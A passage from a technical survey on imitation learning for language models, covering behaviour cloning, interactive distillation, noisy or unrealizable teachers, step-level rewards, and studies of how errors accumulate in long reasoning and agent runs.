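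Foster and colleagues suspect that error amplification in language models comes from difficulty learning the expert's distribution in the first place, which could be due to architecture, data or optimisation. If they are right, the remedy is to learn the distribution better, and next-token prediction is not doomed in the way LeCun's slide suggested.

### What an expert on call could add

A learner that questions the expert cannot, in general, do better still, as a counterexample with two states and two actions shows. The learner stays in the state where it starts. In most runs that is a common state, where no action earns a reward. About once in n runs it is a rare state, where the expert takes either action a or action b at every step, and the learner earns 1 for each step at which it matches the expert.

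After n runs, there is a 37% chance that the learner has never seen the rare state. It then has to guess, and half the time it guesses wrong and loses H in reward whenever the rare state comes up. The expected shortfall is about 0.18H/n. Access to an expert doesn't help, because the expert cannot advise on a state that has not yet occurred. Poor recoverability is not the cause either, since μ is 1 here. Therefore, no method can improve on cloning's bound by more than a constant factor for every class of policies, although interaction does help with some classes.

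In this example, the learner makes the same mistake H times because it never learned the right action. It would do so even if its steps came in random order, so its errors do not compound.

If the expert acts at random, as a language model does when it samples its answers, learning is slower. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the bound becomes

√(σ² · log|Π| / n) + R · log|Π| / n

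where σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward. Halving the first term takes four times as many solutions, while halving the second takes only twice as many. With a single final grade of 0 or 1, σ² is at most 1/4, so H still does not appear. If each step can earn 1, σ² can be as large as H², and the number of solutions needed then grows quadratically with the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove that learners who can question the expert face the same worst case.

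### Horizon in the experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training neural networks to imitate expert networks. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert but started from random weights, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not receive more total reward. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. For a given number of recorded expert runs, the clone fell short of the expert by about the same amount at every horizon. In the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons up to 300, longer runs gave slightly better clones, perhaps because each recording contained more examples.

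The language task was less favourable to this view. A small GPT-2 model had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets in exactly H more symbols, closing every open bracket in the right order. It earned a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of recordings fixed, the clone fell further behind the expert as H grew. The gap also grew with H in a simple driving game with obstacles, but less sharply.

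Foster and colleagues attribute both results to the expert becoming more complex as the task gets longer, which increases log|Π|. As a rough measure of complexity, they used the logarithm of the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices. This grew with H in the bracket task and much less in the driving game, which fits their explanation. But they did not hold complexity fixed while changing H, so compounding errors could still account for part of the effect. The paper's introduction describes performance on the bracket task as "largely independent" of H, which is hard to reconcile with the reported results. Long reasoning problems are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since longer problems usually require more of the solver.

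The experiments also give little evidence that the loss function is decisive. In Walker2d and the driving game, clones trained with squared error did about as well as those trained with logarithmic loss.

DAgger's success in earlier work is compatible with the theorem. Foster and colleagues say those studies generally used other losses and did not test how much the loss mattered. They also suggest that interaction may have helped for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In the kart game, for example, a linear steering model could hardly have reproduced a human driver exactly.

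### Copying an expert from the same model

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, ran the comparison on reasoning language models. They first trained an expert by reinforcement learning on final answers. Then they trained the same starting model to imitate the expert, either by supervised fine-tuning on the expert's solutions or by on-policy distillation. The student had the same architecture as the expert, so the expert was realizable, meaning that some setting of the student's weights would reproduce it exactly.

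| Task | Starting model | Longest answer in training | Non-realizable expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1,024 tokens | Ground-truth solutions |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, already fine-tuned on reasoning traces | 4,096 tokens | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8,192 tokens | Not tested |

The task in Countdown is to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, such as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) for the numbers 8, 3, 2 and 1 and the target 24. DeepScaleR is a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The team used MATH and AIME, an American high-school competition, to test models trained on DeepScaleR.

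On all three tasks, fine-tuning on the expert's solutions brought the student up to the expert's accuracy. On-policy distillation from the same expert did not make the student more accurate or help it learn faster. If errors compounded badly in ordinary reasoning, the fine-tuned student should have fallen behind, since the answers were several thousand tokens long.

Fine-tuning fell well short of the expert when the expert was not realizable. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves more than 95% of GSM8K problems, but the much smaller student could not reach that level by imitating it.

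The same difference appeared in two side effects that researchers often blame on fine-tuning. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than those in training, students of the realizable expert matched it under both methods, while the student trained on ground-truth solutions did much worse. After GSM8K training, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.5 points with the realizable expert and by more than 2 points with ground-truth solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training data, not the fine-tuning method, caused the damage.

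These results are strong evidence against compounding error as the usual explanation, but the experiment changed more than realizability. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning leave a model fairly close to where it started, so the realizable experts also wrote in a style similar to the student's. The non-realizable experts' solutions were both harder for the student to represent and less similar to its own style. Testing an expert with the student's architecture but a very different style would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment also did not test on-policy distillation from the non-realizable experts, so Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier work, in which small models learned from much larger ones, for evidence that interaction helps in that case.

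### A gap with only one step

Zhang and colleagues treat the entire answer as one action to explain why interaction might help when the student cannot match the expert. This sets the horizon H to 1, so there are no later steps in which errors could compound.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of problem. For each type, the expert nearly always gives an elegant solution that the student cannot reproduce, but one time in 100 it gives a plodding solution that the student can. The student has two plodding methods for each type. Only one works, and the student cannot tell which from a demonstration of the elegant solution.

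After 10,000 demonstrations, the student has seen about 10 for each type, and for 90% of the types all of them were elegant. It has to guess on those types, so it fails on about 45% of problems. With 100,000 demonstrations it still fails on about 18%. A student that can query the expert's probability of writing a given answer needs only one query per type, because the expert gives the working method a probability of 1% and the other method zero.

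In general, let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best available student policy gives an answer and the probability that the expert gives it. In the example, C is 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner limited to N demonstrations falls short by at least a constant times

min(1, C · log|Π| / N)

If the expert is realizable, meaning the student can copy it exactly, C is 1 and the difficulty disappears. Otherwise C can be arbitrarily large, even when both the expert and the best student policy answer every problem correctly.

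Access to the expert's probabilities does not always rescue the student, because they reflect more than correctness. Zhang and colleagues write the expert's score for an answer as

α · (reward) + h + b

where α measures how strongly the score follows the reward, h contains the expert's other preferences, and b depends only on the problem. Suppose the student's average score is within ε of the best it could achieve, and that no policy scoring this well gains more than δ from h, compared with the best student policy. The student's success rate is then at most (ε + δ)/α below that policy's.

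Whether a student loses reward by imitating an expert it cannot match depends on which answers it can produce. In a geometric example, an answer is a point (x, y) that earns a reward if y is at least 0. The expert's answers are scattered around (−2, 2). One student can move its answers up and down but has to keep them centred on x = 0. On-policy distillation centres them on (0, 2), where the student succeeds 97.7% of the time. Another student can only move its answers along the diagonal y = x. The closest it can get to the expert is (0, 0), where it succeeds half the time. It would succeed more often further up the diagonal, but its answers would be less like the expert's.

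Language models often differ in ways that have little effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 AIME answers from each. The distributions of answer lengths differed by 30% in total variation, where 0% means identical distributions and 100% means no overlap. The frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy differed by only 5.5. A bound on the loss of accuracy based on the total difference between the two models' answers would therefore greatly overestimate the loss here.

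They also distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's average accuracy on AIME rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When they estimated (ε + δ)/α from 162 saved versions of the student, the value was lower for the Skywork teacher. This agrees with the theory, but they compared only two teachers, and the estimate uses the students' measured accuracy, so a trainer could not have used it to choose a teacher in advance.

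### Consequences for step-level reward

On this view, a step-level reward has no compounding error to correct when the student can represent the expert's policy and there are enough recorded solutions. If it beats supervised fine-tuning on solutions from people or much larger models, the likely reason is that the student could not copy those solutions. A fairer comparison would fine-tune on solutions from an expert trained from the same starting model. Choudhury's household agent fell far short of its expert after fine-tuning. For this view to hold, the gap would have to come from an expert the model could not represent, too few demonstrations, or incomplete training.

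The one-step argument also weakens the case for preferring step rewards to outcome rewards. When H = 1, the two are identical, yet the student still gains from feedback on its own answers. Outcome rewards also provide that feedback, so the extra effort of using step rewards would need another justification, such as easier credit assignment. Step rewards would not help with the rare state in the lower bound either, because a learner that never reaches that state receives no reward there.

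On this view, step scores look more promising as an alternative to a teacher's probabilities. If the scores measured correctness accurately, h would have little effect, but any bias in a PRM's scores would have the same effect as h.

The evidence also does not show that training on the model's own traces is unnecessary. Every realizable expert in these experiments came from reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on its own answers. Fine-tuning then copied the expert with little compute, but reinforcement learning had to produce it first, and step scores might make that stage faster. Zhang and colleagues leave open the related question of why on-policy distillation can train models more efficiently than reinforcement learning on final answers. They think the answer may require a theory of how dense rewards work over many steps, which a one-step model cannot supply.

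## What interaction adds when the expert is noisy or beyond the learner's reach

Cloning avoids a penalty for longer tasks if the learner can represent the expert exactly and trains on demonstrations without mistakes. Language models rarely learn under these conditions. Small models often copy much larger ones, and worked solutions contain mistakes whether people or models wrote them. Interaction, which means asking the expert about states the learner reaches, can help in both cases. The theory covers expert labels and teacher probabilities, so applying it to step-level reward is mostly inference.

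### When no available model matches the expert

Rohatgi and colleagues ask how close a learner can get to the expert when every model in its class is slightly wrong. Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between a model's traces and the expert's. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(learned model) ≤ C_apx · D²(best model in the class) + a term that vanishes with more data

They prove that C_apx can be of order H for next-token training with the logarithmic loss, even when no model gives any token a probability near zero. If the reward for a trace lies between 0 and 1, a model falls short of the expert by at most D. Suppose the best model has a D² of 0.0001, so it loses at most 1 percentage point. Over 100 steps, ignoring constants, training may settle on a model with a D² of 0.01, which could lose 10 points. A factor of H in the squared distance therefore becomes a factor of √H in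 the possible loss of reward.

The logarithmic loss is also very sensitive to rare events. If a model gives zero probability to a token that the expert writes once in a million traces, a single occurrence of that token in the data makes the loss infinite and rules the model out, however good it is otherwise. In distillation, the trainer can prevent this by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm, but this does not remove the factor of H.

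C_apx can still be of order H when the expert labels the learner's own states. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for any method that fixes the policy one step at a time, using only the expert's behaviour up to that step and the policies already chosen. The result covers forward training, the predecessor of DAgger, and holds even with unlimited data. However, the proof uses a separate policy for each step, which a language model does not have, and the best model in its example has a D² of only 2^(−H). With 20 steps, that is about one in a million, and a D² 20 times as large would still reduce reward by less than half a percentage point.

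The recordings contain enough information to avoid the problem. The ρ-estimator compares models by the probabilities they give to whole traces, and limits the influence of any one trace. This reduces C_apx to a constant, but the method is impractical for large classes of models. For a simple class with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm working from recordings can make C_apx grow more slowly than every power of H, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could reach something like √H, and whether other kinds of interaction could do better.

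*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) partly answers the question about interaction. Its algorithm also achieves a constant C_apx if the teacher provides its full next-token distribution at every prefix the student generates. But the algorithm keeps a separate weight for every model in the class, which is impossible for neural networks of useful size.

The lower bound covers only methods that cannot look ahead, which is the restriction that matters for step-level reward. A score for whether a line is correct, given the text before it, has the same restriction. It can lead a weak model into a valid solution method that the model cannot finish. The lower bound does not cover advantages, which take later steps into account, or outcome rewards. Misspecification is therefore a reason to prefer scores that reflect the learner's own chance of success over scores for correctness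 alone.

### When the expert makes random mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that the learner could represent but never observes cleanly. At each step, the action comes from the clean expert π* with probability 1 − η and from a noise distribution ν otherwise:

π_η = (1 − η)π* + ην

The learner's goal is to match π*. Sriraman and colleagues propose this model to explain why on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning even when teacher and student share an architecture. (Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage in their own experiments.)

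Suppose the learner knows η and ν and corrects for them. After training on n recordings, its squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is at most of order

(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^(−(H+2)) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

where κ measures how much probability the noise gives to actions that the policies themselves would take, and is 1 if the policies are deterministic. In the worst case, every method that relies on recordings faces a penalty of at least order η(1 − η)^(−(H+1)), so the exponential growth in H is real.

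Interaction helps when the expert is noisy because a recorded run continues from the corrupted action. If one corruption can make the rest of a run worthless, only recordings with no corruption in the first 99 steps show what the expert does at step 100. An interactive learner chooses which states to ask about, so a wrong answer from the expert does not move it to another state, and it can ask again and take the majority answer.

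For a deterministic expert, Sriraman and colleagues give an interactive algorithm whose error is at most of order

log|Π| / ((1 − α(1+ρ))² · n)

after n rounds. Here α is an upper limit on the noise rate, ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action, and α(1+ρ) has to be below 1. H does not appear, and the learner does not need to know η or ν. The table shows how much each bound multiplies the data requirement for a clean deterministic expert, leaving out constants and taking ρ as close to zero.

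| Noise rate η | Steps H | Recordings with no corruption | Multiplier for recordings | Multiplier for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.003% | 51,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 24,000 | 1.02 |

The penalty depends mainly on ηH, the expected number of corruptions in a run. With one corruption per run, recordings are still a reasonable source of data, but with ten they are close to useless. The worst-case lower bound for the middle row is about 4,200, so the true penalty there is large even if 51,000 overstates it.

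Interaction has a weaker guarantee when the clean expert acts at random. Without any condition on κ, the interactive bound for reaching an error of ε is on the order of H²/(1 − η)² · log|Π|/ε² rounds. At H = 100, that is about 10,200 · log|Π|/ε² for 1% noise and 12,300 · log|Π|/ε² for 10% noise. The corresponding bounds for recordings are 175 · log|Π|/ε² and 418,000 · log|Π|/ε². So at 1% noise, the theory gives no reason to prefer interaction on a 100-step task.

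Sriraman and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers that add 31 numbers between 0 and 6 and report the remainder after dividing by 7. The transformers write down the running total after each number. The clean expert was almost perfect. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of replacing each total with a random digit, and after its first wrong total, everything it wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of its runs had no mistakes.

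With the clean expert, students learned fastest through fine-tuning. With the noisy one, they learned nothing from fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million expert runs. The only students to succeed in this comparison used a variant of distillation called NAIL, and they reached perfect accuracy. During training, a NAIL student always writes its most likely token, while a student in standard distillation samples its tokens. Sampling leads to mistakes, after which the noisy expert's advice is random. Students that sampled with a little randomness could also solve the task, but they did worse with more.

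DAgger's expert showed the learner how to recover from mistakes, but the noisy adder gives no useful guidance after a mistake. The successful students learned by staying where its advice was still good, so the experiment is evidence that interaction protects a learner from corrupted data. It does not test whether interaction teaches recovery.

The second experiment used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. At a sampling temperature of 1, the teacher solved about 60% of the test problems. Every interactive method then did much better than fine-tuning, and the best raised the student's accuracy from 9% to about 40%. At a temperature of 4, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, the teacher solved none of the problems and often wrote gibberish. Only NAIL variants then improved on the student's starting accuracy.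 A high temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the teacher can still rank the next tokens of a sensible solution even when it can't write one. The advantage of interactive methods over fine-tuning at temperature 1 probably has another cause, since the student was much smaller than the teacher and may not have been able to represent the teacher's policy.

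A teacher can also give useful scores on problems it can't solve. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compares teachers trained only with the student's recipe to teachers that had extra training after it. The teachers with extra training helped their students slightly more on problems the teachers always got wrong than on problems they got right. The other teachers were ineffective even when they solved every training problem. A teacher's share of wrong answers is therefore a poor estimate of η.

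The theory also assumes that the policy class is finite and contains the clean expert, and that the learner knows the corruption process, except in the deterministic case. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result does not establish whether useful guidance will be available in unfamiliar environments.

Part of the argument should also apply to step scores. A wrong score does not change the text, so it cannot make the states that follow worse. If a scorer were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority of nine scores for the same line would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Errors in labels from fresh continuations are roughly independent in this way. But a trained PRM gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring a line nine times only repeats any mistake, and the theorem does not cover errors of this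 kind.

### When the learner can judge steps but not copy them

A student may be able to tell which steps lead to a right answer without being able to reproduce an expert's habits. Viano and colleagues build a theory on this difference. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's value function, but not necessarily the expert's policy. The value function Qᴱ(s, a) is the expected reward if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert then takes over.

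Suppose an expert can word each of 100 lines in two equally good ways and chooses between them by a rule too complicated for the learner. To copy the expert, the learner would have to identify one of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. The value function doesn't depend on the wording, since both versions of a line are equally good.

Their algorithm, OVI, learns the policy for one step at a time. For step h it works as follows:

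1. Run the policy learned so far up to step h, many times, and ask the expert what it would do in each state reached.
2. Find the value function in the class that most favours the expert's choices over the learner's.
3. Make the actions that this function rates highly more likely.
4. Repeat the second and third operations many times and average the resulting policies.

A policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every value function in the class also does so under the true one, so by the performance difference lemma its expected reward is close to the expert's. OVI uses no observed rewards, whereas AggreVaTe must record the outcome when the expert finishes the run.

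For a task with a single final grade between 0 and 1, the guarantee requires on the order of H⁵/ε⁴ expert queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 steps and an error of 0.1, that is a billion queries. A variant needs on the order of H³/ε² queries, or 100,000 in the same example, but its bound on the number of learner runs is no better. OVI reduces what the learner has to represent, but its dependence on the horizon is worse than that of cloning or DAgger.

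Recordings cannot replace the queries. Suppose a learner first moves to state b or state c and then chooses between two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0. The expert always goes to b, but it would also have acted correctly in c, so both first moves have the same value. A learner that chooses by value alone therefore goes to c half the time. No recording shows the right action there, so the learner has to guess, and its expected loss is 1/4 however many recordings it has. One query to the expert in c would be enough to find the right action. Viano and colleagues prove a loss of this size for offline methods that derive their policy from value functions. They also show that offline methods of any kind may need a number of recordings proportional to the number of states, even with only two candidate value functions and two steps.

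The experiments tested a simplified OVI, which learns one policy for all steps, on four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did better than either at every size. DAgger's decline shows that labels on the right states are not enough if the learner cannot fit them.

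This is the result on imperfect experts that comes closest to supporting step-level reward. Viano and colleagues compare representing Qᴱ in a reasoning task to having an architecture that can express a PRM, and representing only the reward to having a checker for final answers. They prove that, in general, being able to represent the reward is not enough even when the learner can query the expert, because the learner may know which final states are good without knowing which moves lead there. That proof does not apply to text, where the effect of writing a token is known in advance. For text, the difference is computational. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens, a learner with only a checker may have to search 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers, while one with accurate values can make 100 choices among 50,000 tokens.

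Extending this theorem to an actual PRM is still an inference. OVI builds its policy from value functions, so it can act on whatever they can evaluate. In ordinary training the PRM and the policy are separate networks, and the PRM may give a high score to a good line that the policy almost never writes. OVI also learns its values from the expert's choices in the learner's own states, while a PRM trained on human labels or on continuations is not trained on those choices. Viano and colleagues have not tested OVI on language models.

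### What a teacher's probabilities leave out

On-policy distillation already gives every token a score, so its limits are relevant to step rewards. Liu and colleagues study it for students that cannot match their teacher. Let L be the reverse KL divergence of a student's whole traces from the teacher's, and L* the lowest value of L that any student in the class can reach. If the teacher reveals its full distribution at every state, their algorithm achieves

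L ≤ constant × B × (L* + log(|Π|/δ)/T)

after T traces, which is the best possible guarantee up to constants. B limits how much of the divergence can come from rare traces with very large losses. H does not appear in the formula, but B can grow with it. If the divergence at one step can be as large as G, B can be as large as HG.

Standard objectives have no such guarantee, because a new student's score is computed on text that earlier students wrote. Suppose one student turns word problems into systems of equations and gets them wrong. Another uses plain arithmetic and gets them right, but would do badly if it had to continue from a half-finished system of equations. If training starts with the first student, the traces are full of equations, so the second student scores worse on them and the trainer keeps the first. Liu and colleagues prove that DAgger-style and distillation objectives can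 fail in this way in a task with two steps and two candidate students, even though one student is nearly perfect.

The correction gives less weight to text that the student under evaluation would rarely write, and limits the loss from any one trace. The example does not show how often the problem occurs, because distillation in practice adjusts a single student gradually. A trainer who reused old traces with step scores could have the same problem.

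Interaction can also require more data than imitating the teacher's traces if the teacher's feedback reveals too little. Thinking Machines Lab's version of on-policy distillation uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. According to Liu and colleagues, in the worst case this raises the number of traces needed by a factor close to the vocabulary size, if the class of students is large enough and the teacher may give their traces very low probabilities. Traces written by the teacher avoid this increase because their tokens show what the teacher prefers.

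The theorem is about teacher probabilities, but the reasoning behind it seems to apply to step-level rewards with little change, since these also score only what the model wrote.

Teacher probabilities can also cause trouble on long tasks for a reason unrelated to the student's mistakes. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that learns from several teachers. Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers moves the student towards a weighted average of their probabilities, while reverse KL moves it towards a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities together. Under reverse KL, a misleading teacher with a small weight can therefore suppress a correct answer by giving it an extremely low probability.

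In Di and colleagues' long-horizon example, an expert with a weight of 0.9 chooses the correct first token 99% of the time. After that token it is nearly certain of each later one, but after the wrong token it chooses at random between two options. A second teacher, with a weight of 0.1, always chooses at random. The formula for the reverse-KL target gives the correct first token a probability of 98% when the answer has one token, 85% when it has 40, and 11% when it has 100. The probability falls because the formula uses a geometric mean, which inflates the combined probability of many unlikely continuations, and there are far more of these after the wrong token. Di and colleagues suggest treating the starting model as a second teacher when training limits how far the student can move from it, so the effect may also matter with only one real teacher. A reward that gave no credit to answers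 beginning with the wrong token would not favour that token in this way.

There is some evidence that real teachers can be out of a student's reach. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers from the same family, each with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The best-performing teacher was the least effective. The predictor of success was whether a teacher's token scores separated the student's correct traces from its incorrect ones. A trainer would need the same from a PRM.

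## Whether errors accumulate in the reasoning of current models

The bounds for imitation learning give the maximum harm that mistakes can do, but they don't show how much harm mistakes usually do in a language model's reasoning. Some researchers study what a model does in the steps after a mistake. Others measure how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This decline is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because several processes can produce it.

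### Planting errors in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

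All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when they had to do only one. They had trouble doing both while keeping a running total, and their accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

Either the length of the history or the errors in it could have caused this fall. In the planted-error test, the team separated these causes by varying the share of wrong answers in the history and measuring accuracy at turn 100. They judged each turn only by whether it correctly updated the previous total.

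With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it. The drop was smaller for larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. Planting errors in the history reduced accuracy further, and larger models had no advantage here.

The results changed when the Qwen3 models ran with thinking switched on, writing a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed about the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the models approach each turn afresh because they don't see their thinking from earlier turns. Training can't be the whole explanation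 if earlier errors still affect the same models when thinking is off.

The thinking models seem to have avoided the effect by not using their earlier answers, since their reasoning did not refer back to them. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models that do not think, but only because the task requires nothing from those turns except the latest total. Neither result shows what happens within a single chain of thought, where a wrong line stays in the context while the model writes later ones, and the team did not plant errors there.

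Telling models to check the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary helped less. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Errors that persist without multiplying

A mistake can also make everything after it wrong without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger to keep for 400 steps. At each step, the model had to count the records so far, add two numbers, copy some text and recognise any record it had already seen. It never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps.

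Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not returned to the true count 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, each later message came with a reminder of the true count, and the model returned to it within two steps every time.

Each wrong count was still one more than the count before it, so every later count followed correctly from the previous line even though it was wrong. The same is true of the lines after 94 + 30 = 114 in the pencil problem. The reminder played the role of DAgger's expert because it supplied the right number and not just a low score. The reminder came before every message, so the experiment does not show whether a single correction would be enough.

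The ledger also shows why a rising error rate is weak evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. The model's error rate at recognising repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Part of the rise came from records that repeated after 150 or 300 steps, which are harder to recognise and could appear only late in the run. When records repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The rest of the rise came from false alarms, which became more common as the list of old records grew.

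*The Deterministic Horizon* directly measured how often one error follows another. It tested models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as rearranging a list by swapping adjacent items and tracking variables through a program. The models made an error on 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of the steps that followed an error. This gives the ratio of 2.87 mentioned earlier, though differences in problem difficulty may account for part of it.

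### When it matters that errors breed errors

It is tempting to conclude from figures like 3.1% and 8.9% that long solutions fail more often than independent slips would predict. This is wrong when every step has to be right. The chance of a flawless solution is then

(1−ε₁) · (1−ε₂) · … · (1−ε_H)

where εₕ is the error rate at step h if all the earlier steps were correct. After the first error the solution has already failed, and further errors cannot make it fail again. If we take 3.1% as the error rate after a clean history, a 20-step solution is flawless 53% of the time. It makes no difference whether the rate after an error is 3.1%, 8.9% or 100%.

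For a given average error rate, clustering makes flawless solutions slightly more common because it concentrates the errors in fewer solutions. In this example, the average rate is about 3.3% per step, and 53% of solutions are flawless. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 51% of solutions would be flawless.

Flawless solutions are rarer than the simple formula predicts if the error rate rises with length even after an error-free history. *The Deterministic Horizon* fits such a model to GPT-4o, with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of a flawless solution falls to one half at 22 steps, compared with 35 steps at a constant 2%. However, the paper estimated these rates from the decline in overall accuracy on deeper puzzles, not from error-free histories. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy after an error-free history and found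 that the largest models hardly got worse over 100 turns.

Errors that make later errors more likely can matter when a partly wrong solution still has some value. Suppose a solution is scored by its number of wrong steps. If an error raises the error rate from 3.1% to 8.9% for the next step only, the expected number of wrong steps in 20 rises from 0.62 to 0.66. The increase is small because most steps follow a correct one. An error that affected every later step, like the planted count in the ledger, would increase the number of wrong steps far more.

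They also matter when the model can recover. Suppose a solution goes off track with probability 1% at each step, and an off-track solution returns with some other fixed probability. The table shows how often the solution ends on track.

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

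Success falls towards zero if a model never recovers from its errors, but with even a little recovery it levels off at r/(r + ε), where r is the recovery rate and ε is the error rate. Self-conditioning would lower this level by reducing r. With an error rate of 1%, for example, cutting the recovery rate from 10% to 5% would reduce long-run success from 91% to 83%. To judge how much a model could gain from learning to continue after its mistakes, we therefore need to know how often it already recovers.

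### Recovery in agents

Agents, which use tools over many turns, have more opportunities to notice a mistake than a model writing a single text. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tested agents on 68 data-analysis tasks, each made up of about 33 requests, many of which build on earlier results. The best of the five models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48% accuracy. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task.

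The most common long-horizon errors were cascade errors, in which the agent handled the current request properly but relied on a wrong result from an earlier turn. This is again persistence, like dividing 114 by 4 correctly. The 47-point fall probably exaggerates the effect of persistence, because later requests can depend on more of the earlier results and may require the agent to undo or combine previous changes. The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps on average on later requests, so they may have checked less.

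Xu and colleagues then tried a simple way to help agents recover. Once in each task, they cleared the agent's code environment, which deleted its stored variables but left the conversation intact. They grouped the tasks by how accurately the agent had handled the requests after that point when there was no reset. The reset helped slightly where that accuracy was below 70% and hurt considerably where it was higher.

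They conclude that a reset removes useful work as well as errors. That may be right, but the grouping alone would produce part of the pattern. Even if the reset does nothing, a task that goes badly in one run tends to go better in the next by chance, and one that goes well tends to go worse.

Agents that fail often had evidence available that could have revealed the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a later observation or message contradicted it, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged some problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

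These figures do not give a recovery rate, because a sample of failures excludes any agent that corrected its mistake and finished the task. The annotator was also a language model. The study still shows that noticing a problem is not enough to fix it. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

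Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They found something similar in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping task WebShop and 48% on the household game ALFWorld. They warn that deciding whether a step in these tasks is correct is a matter of judgement.

Agents can also fail at longer tasks without first making a small mistake. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding necessary actions or combining several tasks into one. They define a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, so wasted actions do not count. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, performance declined as tasks grew longer. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the dominant problems,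 and rewarding correct arithmetic would do little to prevent either.

### From exponential decay to a half-life

Yann LeCun's 2023 argument that language models are "doomed" assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Under these assumptions, the probability of success falls exponentially with the length of the solution, but the length at which a model usually fails depends on its error rate per step. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would still succeed half the time at about 6,900 steps.

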